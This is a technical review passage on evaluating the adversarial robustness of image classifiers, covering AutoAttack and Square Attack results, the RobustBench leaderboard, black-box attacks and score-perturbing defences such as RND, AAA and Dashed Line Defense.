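Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 under L-infinity limits and six under L2 limits. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

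Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences mean little, but drops of 30 points are too large to come from sampling.

Square Attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 17 of the 49 models, compared with 45 for APGD-T. The table shows the robust accuracy of eight models under each attack. The MNIST radius is 0.3, the ImageNet radius is 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 radii are about 8/255.

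| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Madry) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, level-set defence | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement for the softmax loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
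| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial training (Madry) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| MNIST, training on generated attacks | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.38% |

On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest attack on eight of the nine models, lowering accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than the best gradient-based attack and coming within 0.2 points of all four attacks combined. APGD-T had already reduced accuracy on the ninth model to zero. On the Madry model, a single run of 5,000 queries left accuracy at 88.56%, close to the 88.25% from the million-query test described earlier.

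Square Attack was also the strongest attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the model's output changes abruptly and its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial changes. But the standard budget was too small for this defence. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy on 500 images to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy that remained after the full AutoAttack.

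Square Attack was clearly weaker than APGD-T on nearly all the other models. The accuracy under the best gradient-based attack minus the accuracy under all four attacks gives an upper bound on Square Attack's contribution. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at exactly 8/255, this bound is at most 0.30 points on 19 models and never more than 2.17. The true contribution may be smaller, since the gradient-based attacks don't all break the same images.

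Two of the CIFAR-10 rows help explain why Square Attack adds so little there. On the level-set defence and the replacement for the softmax loss, Square Attack would have shown that an evaluation relying on cross-entropy was unreliable, but APGD-T, with its better loss, showed this more thoroughly. AutoAttack therefore applies a strong remedy for the most common kind of masking before Square Attack starts.

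Square Attack would be unsafe as a replacement for the other attacks. Croce and Hein say it falls short of the best attack by about 70 points at most, but the gap is larger for a CIFAR-10 model in their appendix, on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and APGD-T left 0.01%.

### Is the last step worth its cost?

In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack on and off and measured the effect on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three robust models and one k-winners-take-all model. The table covers the L-infinity tests without random starting points or averaging over repeated gradients. A pass is one forward or backward pass through the model, and the last two columns give averages per image.

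| Model | Success rate, first two attacks | Success rate, first three | Success rate, all four | Passes, first three | Passes, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 3,290 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 2,859 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 2,848 | 5,755 |
| k-winners-take-all ResNet-18 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 1,267 | 1,818 |

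Square Attack roughly doubled the computation on the robust models. It raised the success rate in only one of the 24 configurations tested across both norms, and by only a single image.

Square Attack adds the most passes on models where it finds the fewest adversarial examples, because almost all the extra passes are spent on images that never change class. On the WideResNet, 67.8% of the images survived. At 5,000 queries each, they add 3,390 passes to the average per image, close to the measured increase of 3,393. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points with only 551 extra passes, because fewer images reached the last step and many of the attacks stopped early.

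Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on ordinary robust models, and all four attacks on models with suspected gradient masking. This would cut the computation on the WideResNet by 78%. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results support the idea, but the evaluator has to decide whether to suspect masking before running the attack that might reveal it. A defence can mask gradients by accident, as the ballot classifiers did.

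The results also give a stronger reason to drop FAB-T than to drop Square Attack. FAB-T added about 1,850 passes per image on the WideResNet, but it broke at most one extra image on any robust model and none on the model with masked gradients.

The evidence on both sides is narrower than it looks. Melis and colleagues didn't test MNIST, where Square Attack had contributed most in 2020, including against adversarially trained models. The main CIFAR-10 example in Square Attack's favour is k-winners-take-all in both studies, so it should count as one case even though the two papers used different networks.

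Supporters can also rely too much on Square Attack to reveal masked gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that its results are unlikely to be inflated by masked gradients because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need gradients. The argument is fair for a model trained in a standard way but weak for an unusual defence such as Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble, where Square Attack revealed almost none of the masking.

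### Ensembles built automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, whereas *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses an algorithm, AutoAE, to choose the attacks in an ensemble. AutoAE starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per step. It stops when no addition improves the result or when it reaches the step limit.

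In the worked count, APGD-CE breaks three images per step over 100 steps, while Square Attack breaks one image with a limit of 5,000 queries. A rule of this kind would select APGD-CE first and probably never select Square Attack.

Greedy selection has a guarantee here, unlike in the Parsimonious attack. An image that one attack has broken can't be broken again, so each new attack adds less as the ensemble grows, which makes the success rate submodular. Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model used to build the ensemble.

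They built one ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, then ran both unchanged on 45 leading defences. The new ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they gave the lowest robust accuracy known at the time.

The experiment therefore shows that AutoAttack's combination is not the best one for leading robust models, but it is much weaker evidence against including a gradient-free attack. The algorithm scores an attack only by the images it breaks on the model used for construction, and on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model Square Attack breaks almost no additional images. Liu and colleagues also measure computation in gradient evaluations, which doesn't suit an attack that uses none. A fairer test of Square Attack's value would include some models with masked gradients in the construction set.

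Other researchers have tried to replace AutoAttack because it is slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who wanted to test models on a million images, report in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model takes to train. If half the images survived the first three attacks, Square Attack alone would need about 2.5 billion queries.

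The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) follows the gradient of the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. It beat earlier individual attacks on leading robust models, and the PMA paper also combines it with other attacks in two ensembles. But the paper's gradient formula implies that the gradient vanishes when the true class's probability is 1 and the others are 0. PMA could therefore fail in the same way as cross-entropy on a model with saturated probabilities, so an evaluator who uses it alone still needs a separate check for gradient masking.

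*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Less is more?*, builds ensembles for a chosen budget. It selects attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, usually by following gradients, so each run gives robust accuracy at every radius. Square Attack fits poorly in such a set because it searches at a fixed radius.

They compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they hadn't used to build the ensembles. They measured how closely each ensemble approached the best result of all the available attacks across the whole range of radii.

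Under L2, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L-infinity, it matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10. The L2 result strengthens the case that AutoAttack uses many passes for little benefit. However, the measure favours attacks designed to find small perturbations, and a comparison of whole ensembles can't show how much of the difference is due to Square Attack.

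### Running Square Attack on a sample

An evaluator who can't run the last step, Square Attack, on all the survivors could run it on a random sample of them. In the worked count, attacking 60 of the 560 survivors would take at most 300,000 queries instead of 2.8 million. If Square Attack could break 5% of the survivors, the sample would contain at least one of those images about 95% of the time. Any success would be a reason to run the attack on all the survivors.

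This would easily have revealed the weakness of the k-winners-take-all model, where Square Attack broke about 45% of the images that had survived the earlier attacks. It would probably have missed the smallest gains on MNIST, where Square Attack broke less than 1% of the surviving images. The resulting robust accuracy isn't a standard AutoAttack figure, so anyone who reports it should give the sample size and the number of successes.

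## Reading a robustness leaderboard

AutoAttack made it possible to test many models in the same way and rank them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for this, because it was still unclear which defences worked after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples.

The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The L-infinity radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 also has a table for an L2 radius of 0.5. Separate tables cover common corruptions such as fog and noise, which involve no attacker. In the L-infinity and L2 tables, the attacker knows the model completely, so those tables mainly measure white-box robustness.

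Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also provide most of the listed models for download through the RobustBench code repository, in a collection they call the Model Zoo.

### Which defences may enter

RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test fairly well without adaptation. It has three restrictions:

- The gradients must generally be non-zero. Some defences round the input, for example, which leaves a gradient attack with nothing to follow.
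- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same image. Otherwise, an image can be misclassified on one run and correct on the next, and robust accuracy needs a different definition.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image, because computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often mask gradients without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules bias the leaderboard, and offer to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. A defence may be missing from the tables because it is ineligible, so its absence doesn't show that it is weak.

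A new entry also needs a public paper, and its designers must share the model's weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it later.

### Four warnings

AutoAttack warns the user if a model appears to break any of the three restrictions. It gives a fourth warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. That takes at least 21 additional adversarial examples on 10,000 images, but only two on a trial run with 500 images.

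Croce and colleagues added the fourth warning because of the k-winners-take-all defence. Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack against this defence, and running it with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. When they published the paper, the defence was the only entry the leaderboard flagged as potentially unreliable.

The restrictions and warnings still seem to apply. The repository lists the same three restrictions, and in April 2026 the leaderboard still had a column for potentially unreliable evaluations.

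The fourth warning has a low threshold, so it can trigger even when Square Attack rarely succeeds. On the randomised ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues, Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but that is eight times the threshold. An evaluator who leaves out Square Attack to save time also loses this warning.

### The leading entries

The table shows the leading model in each category. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity figures are from 2 April 2026 and the CIFAR-100 figures from 3 April 2026. The other two rows come from the repository's model list and may be older. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the repository's last change as 31 March 2025.

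| Dataset and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit was 66.56% in 2021, and it has risen by about seven points in the five years since.

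Small differences between entries mean little, especially on ImageNet, where RobustBench uses only 5,000 images. The second model on that list scores 59.56%, behind the leader by six images, or 0.12 percentage points. The sampling error of each score is about 0.7 percentage points.

### How to read one entry

Each entry lists clean accuracy (on unaltered images), AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy. Best known accuracy is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted.

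The leading WideResNet correctly classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before AutoAttack and 7,371 afterwards. The attack therefore breaks 1,997 images, or 21% of those the model got right. The best known accuracy is also 73.71%, so nobody has submitted a stronger attack on this model, though one may exist.

The "extra data" column has a cross for this entry, although a note says that its designers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The column evidently counts only real images, so comparing training methods requires reading the notes too.

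The second entry shows why the best known accuracy matters. MeanSparse is an operator that, when added to a trained network, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values. RobustBench lists it on top of the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
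| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Measured with AutoAttack, MeanSparse makes the models 1.6 and 2.1 points more robust. A later evaluation attacked them with Auto-PGD and BPDA, which replaces a part of the model that obstructs gradients when computing them. With these results included, both models are slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. MeanSparse probably removes part of the gradient that AutoAttack needs, although the model as a whole still has non-zero gradients and is eligible for the leaderboard.

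RobustBench ranks entries by best known accuracy, so MeanSparse is second on CIFAR-10 even though its AutoAttack accuracy is higher than the top entry's. It would be first in a paper that reports only AutoAttack accuracy.

A reader should also check how many images an evaluation used before comparing it with the leaderboard. In the repository's tutorial, a CIFAR-10 model has 52% accuracy under a quick test with two gradient attacks, while its leaderboard accuracy is 59.53%. The full evaluation is stronger, so it should give the lower accuracy, but the quick test uses only 50 images and has a sampling error of about seven points.

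### Attackers with only queries or a surrogate

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, December 2024, revised February 2026) tests whether a high AutoAttack score also predicts resistance to an attacker who can't compute the model's gradients.

The researchers attacked nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Square Attack and the Sign Flip Attack use only queries. TREMBA and BASES combine queries with surrogates. TREMBA uses surrogates to learn a compact space of perturbations and then searches it, while BASES uses the target's responses to adjust each surrogate's weight. The remaining attacks transfer adversarial examples from a surrogate.

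Most of these attacks work well on an ordinary ResNet-50. LGV, a transfer attack, and TREMBA each succeeded on 90% of images, and BASES succeeded on 81%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, none of the three succeeded on more than 4%. Quadrupling the query budgets of TREMBA and BASES still left a large gap between their success rates on the two models.

The table gives success rates on seven of the nine models. The surrogates for TREMBA and BASES had ordinary training.

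| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Sign Flip Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
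| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Square Attack is by far the strongest of the four black-box attacks here, and its success rate falls along with AutoAttack's. A large difference on the leaderboard therefore predicts a difference in resistance to query-based attacks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which explains part of this agreement.

Small differences on the leaderboard don't predict how often Square Attack succeeds. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-L are almost four points apart on RobustBench, but Square Attack's success rates on them differ by less than the sampling error. The four most robust models in the table share a training recipe, so they are weaker evidence for a general trend than four independent defences would be.

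The AutoAttack figure greatly underestimates a model's accuracy against an attacker who can only query it. If the success rates are measured on correctly classified images, as a comparison with the leaderboard suggests, Swin-L would keep about 72% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 59.56% under AutoAttack.

*RobustBlack* is less clear about how much adversarial training weakens Square Attack. It reports a 79% success rate both for the ordinary ResNet-50, apparently at 4/255, and for a test at 16/255 with twice the queries. It consistently reports 16% for the robust ResNet-50.

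**A model that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one** is the main exception to the trend among the nine models. It has the highest clean accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet list, 81.48%, and a robust accuracy of 58.50%. But several transfer attacks and BASES succeeded on it more often than on much simpler adversarially trained models. The researchers suspect that adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates fool its ordinary network. AutoAttack doesn't use surrogates, so a leaderboard based on it can miss this weakness.

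The low success rates of the surrogate-based attacks are also partly due to a poor choice of surrogate. With robust surrogates, the success rate of BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's, and that of GHOST, a transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. But against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered the attacks' success rates by an average of 35 percentage points.

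BASES used Swin-B as one of its robust surrogates, and Swin-B has the same training recipe as Swin-L. An attacker might not know the recipe, but could find both models in the Model Zoo. Anyone who deploys a model from the Model Zoo, or a close relative of one, should therefore test it with surrogates from there.

### Defences fitted to AutoAttack

Because the test is fixed, researchers can adjust a defence, even without intending to, until it withstands AutoAttack but remains weak against other attacks. The MeanSparse entries show that an apparent gain of two points can disappear under an attack adapted to the defence.

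Croce and colleagues designed the "best known" column as a remedy and encourage outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. This worked for MeanSparse, but it depends on someone attacking each model. A record holder is a more attractive target than the model in fortieth place, so equal AutoAttack and "best known" figures are weaker evidence further down the table.

An evaluator can expose some weaknesses by giving an existing attack more computation, without designing a new one. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* tested several CIFAR-10 defences with a heavier AutoAttack, which doubled the steps of Auto-PGD and used ten restarts for the gradient attacks and five for Square Attack. Most of the defences lost very little accuracy, but SODEF, which adds a block based on differential equations, lost about nine points.

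Researchers have also partly automated the design of adaptive attacks. Their programs combine known attacks, losses and ways of bypassing parts of a model, and keep the combinations that work best against a given defence. These programs clearly beat AutoAttack on some published defences and do about as well on most. They can't yet replace a person who understands the defence, because they only recombine existing techniques.

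Adaptive attacks need checking too. The first attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had a bug that let perturbations exceed the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports perturbations as large as 160/255, 20 times the limit. The best known robust accuracy is a valid upper bound only if the perturbations that produced it are within epsilon.

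### Small images and larger ones

CIFAR-10 has the most entries, with 75 robust models for the L-infinity limit in the Model Zoo compared with 29 for ImageNet. Testing on 32-pixel images takes little compute, but the best methods on small images may not be the best on larger ones.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists favour different architectures. The ten leading CIFAR-10 models are all residual convolutional networks, mostly WideResNets. The ten leading ImageNet models are all Swin transformers, ConvNeXt networks (a newer convolutional design) or combinations of the two.

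The gap between two designs on CIFAR-10 can also be a poor guide to the gap on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 list, a modified WideResNet has 71.07% robust accuracy and the XCiT-L12 transformer has 57.58%, a gap of more than 13 points. On the ImageNet list, the figures are 48.94% and 47.60%, a gap of just over one point. The models differ in size and training data, so architecture may not be the cause of the change.

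RobustBench keeps a separate table for each dataset. This is enough for a reader who uses the right table, but not for someone whose images are much larger than ImageNet's or of a different kind, such as medical scans.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites a related 2021 criticism by Lorenz and colleagues that AutoAttack's results depend on image resolution and that its perturbations are easy to detect. Detectability matters for a system that screens its inputs, but less for the leaderboard, which tests the classifier alone and counts any misclassified image within the perturbation limit as a successful attack. AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, as an attacker who knew about one would, so it can't measure the robustness of a classifier and detector together.

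### Which epsilon matters

RobustBench uses perturbation limits from earlier research, small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every image within them. They aren't estimates of what a real attacker would do. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may accept visible changes, while someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by any amount but not the rest.

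Croce and colleagues accept this criticism. They call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. They defend fixed limits by arguing that results are comparable only if everyone uses the same ones.

A model with a high robustness score can do worse than an ordinary model on other kinds of image change. In the repository's tutorial, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 74.4% of 1,000 images in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classify between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions in the test.

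Robustness also varies by class, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Croce and colleagues found that the L-infinity models were much less robust on deer than on most other classes. If errors on one class would be especially serious, an evaluator should download the model and measure its robust accuracy on that class, at an epsilon that fits the threat.

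## Defences that change or randomise the scores

SimBA, Square Attack and similar attacks work by comparing scores, so a company that offers a classifier as an online service can hinder them by returning slightly wrong scores. This rarely changes the predicted label, and most customers notice little. The company may want a model that returns different outputs for the same image, although RobustBench excludes such models.

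### How a wrong score misleads the search

Suppose a new square lowers the true margin by 0.01, and a defence adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin the attacker reads. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.071, seven times the improvement. The chance that the better image looks worse is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.01}{0.071}\right) \approx 0.44,$$

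where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The search therefore rejects 44% of such improvements, and it accepts 44% of the steps that raise the margin by 0.01. Large improvements are safer. The search misjudges a drop of 0.10 only 8% of the time.

Random search also stores its lowest reading, in which the noise was probably strongly negative. If that reading was 0.10 too low, a candidate that is truly 0.01 better gets a lower reading only about 4% of the time. The search can then stall even though better images are easy to find.

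An attacker who suspects that the scores are noisy can submit each image several times and average the results, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 100 scores divides the noise by ten and cuts the error rate in the example from 44% to 8%, but each candidate image takes 100 queries.

### Noise added to the input

Random Noise Defense (RND), which Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, adds Gaussian noise to each submitted image before the model classifies it. They prove that the probability of a wrong decision is at most

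$$\frac{2L_0\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h|},$$

where $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $h$ is the true change in the loss, and $L_0$ limits how fast the loss can change. This shows how the noise might work, but an upper bound can't guarantee that the search makes any mistakes. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make the same objection.

To work as a defence, the noise has to be large compared with the attack's steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost always succeeded on a CIFAR-10 model when its probe distance and the noise were both 0.01. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had reported earlier, in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, that even small noise neutralises most query-based attacks.

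More noise lowers accuracy. At a standard deviation of 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet and from 74.9% to 73.0% for an ImageNet ResNet-50.

Qin and colleagues tested an attacker who knew of the defence and averaged the scores. The table gives failure rates under an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The total budget was 10,000 queries in every column, so an attacker who averaged ten readings per candidate could try only a tenth as many candidates.

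| Attack | CIFAR-10, one reading | CIFAR-10, ten readings | ImageNet, one reading | ImageNet, ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Parsimonious | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

They conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That is fair for NES and Parsimonious, which need many steps, but averaging more than halved Square Attack's failure rate without extra queries. Attackers can choose their method, so the Square Attack result matters most.

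RND looks more effective when combined with adversarial training. Square Attack's failure rate rose from 49.9% to 73.0% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and from 15.9% to 38.6% on an ImageNet one, even though the attacker could average up to ten readings. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.1 and 3.5 percentage points, although the paper's introduction describes it as maintained.

### Scores that follow a false curve

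*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) introduced AAA, a defence that changes the logits after the model has classified the image. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope within each one. For a true margin $L$, the attacker reads

$$2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L.$$

Dashed Line Defense, from Fu and colleagues, also uses intervals, but each interval has two branches. On the upper branch, the reading falls as the true margin falls. On the lower branch, it rises. The position of the true margin within the interval decides which branch applies, and the branches alternate every 2% of the interval's length. With $l$ for the distance from the bottom of the interval, the two readings, measured from the same point, are

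$$h\tau + (1-h)\,l \quad \text{and} \quad h\tau - h\,l.$$

Here are four readings with the settings from their experiments, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$.

| True margin | Reading under linear AAA | Reading under Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.37 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |

Under linear AAA, each change that improves the attack appears to make it worse, so an ordinary search rejects it. An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the reported score instead of lowering it. The sine version of AAA makes the reported score rise in some ranges and fall in others, to mislead searches in both directions.

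In 2026, two groups defeated the sine version by reversing the search whenever it stalls. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks then took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Fu and colleagues found that reversal cut an ImageNet model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine defence, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear one.

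AAA reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in tests by Javeri and colleagues. It can also improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are correct.

Dashed Line Defense keeps every label and is meant to work even if the attacker reverses the search. In the table, a search at a true margin of 5.1 accepts the image at 4.0 because the reading drops to 0.60. Every better image in that interval has a higher reading, so the search is stuck unless one step takes the margin below zero. A reversed search gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

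Fu and colleagues tested several informed attackers, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 after each version of Square Attack. Simulated annealing accepts some worse images, with a probability that falls over time.

| Search rule | No defence | AAA, sine version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
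| Reverse after a stall | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse images half the time | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

They treat 60.9% as the defence's worst case. But simulated annealing only reduces the undefended model's accuracy to 58.1%, while the ordinary attack reduces it to 1.6%. The result in the last row is therefore due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence.

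The experiment also leaves out the most obvious informed attack, which is to calculate the true margin from a single reading. Anyone who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can do this, including an evaluator, who has the code. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which branch a reading comes from, but their formula always puts the lower branch in the bottom 30% of an interval and the upper branch in the rest. A reading of 0.60, for example, can only come from a true margin of $(1.8 - 0.6)/0.3 = 4$.

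They reject a version that picks the branch at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both readings appear. They say this would take five queries on average if the branches are equally likely, but the correct average is three, the same as the number of coin tosses needed to see both sides.

### Random scaling

Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by a positive random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the ratio of any two probabilities becomes

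$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

The cat photograph from earlier has probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, so its margin is 0.32. For the same image, the attacker sees a margin of about 0.15 when $m = 0.5$ and about 0.79 when $m = 3$.

With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.1% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and to 48.5% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The defence also made confidence scores less reliable, with calibration error on the ResNet-18 rising from 2.7% to 4.5%.

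On the ImageNet model, successful attacks took an average of only 14 queries. The starting stripes and first few squares evidently make the model misclassify many images without much help from the scores, and a defence that leaves the predicted labels unchanged cannot prevent that. At twice the radius, Square Attack succeeded on 86.9% of the images despite the defence.

Dashtbani and colleagues also found that raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased the success rate by only about two percentage points, which they interpreted as genuine robustness. But a stalled search would also gain little from extra queries, and their test with averaging supports this explanation. Averaging 25 readings per image raised the success rate on the ResNet-18 to 75.7%. Under RND with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same technique raised it from 89.8% to 97.0%.

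An attacker who knows how the defence works may have a better option than averaging. The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, and the difference of logits ratio used in AutoAttack does not depend on $m$. The noise would therefore not affect a search that compared this ratio. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging, so it is still unclear how strong their defence is against an informed attacker.

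### Gradient confusion

The defence by Javeri and colleagues returns the same scores each time an image is submitted. For each query, it calculates the true gradient of the margin, then searches for nearby probabilities whose apparent gradient points in a different direction. It preserves the top label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the time needed to classify an image.

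This defence also changes the class probabilities more than Random Logit Scaling or RND does. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for RND. The average is above the intended limit of 0.5, so the final corrections to the scores may push some of the changes past that limit.

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%.

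The tests with informed attackers are weak because neither of the attacks tested was designed for gradient confusion. On ViT-B/16, Javeri and colleagues found that averaging succeeded on 24.0% of the images and the Pendulum attack on 30.1%, both worse than ordinary Square Attack. Averaging wastes queries when the output never varies, and the Pendulum attack targets the wave in AAA.

The proposed mechanism may also explain only part of the large drop in attack success. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient was on average about 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A small step in a direction that far off still achieves about 90% of the best possible decrease, so something else, such as distorted differences between distant images, probably contributes.

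### A harder search and a more robust model

These experiments support the claim that a defence can make each query less useful, but not the stronger claim that the model has become robust. For defences that preserve labels, the fall in attack success is not evidence of how many adversarial examples exist.

In the Dashed Line experiment, Square Attack found adversarial examples for 98.4% of the images on a WideResNet without the defence. The defence never changes a label, so those examples also fool the defended model. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.6%, although running the same attack through the defence gives a measured accuracy of 72.3%.

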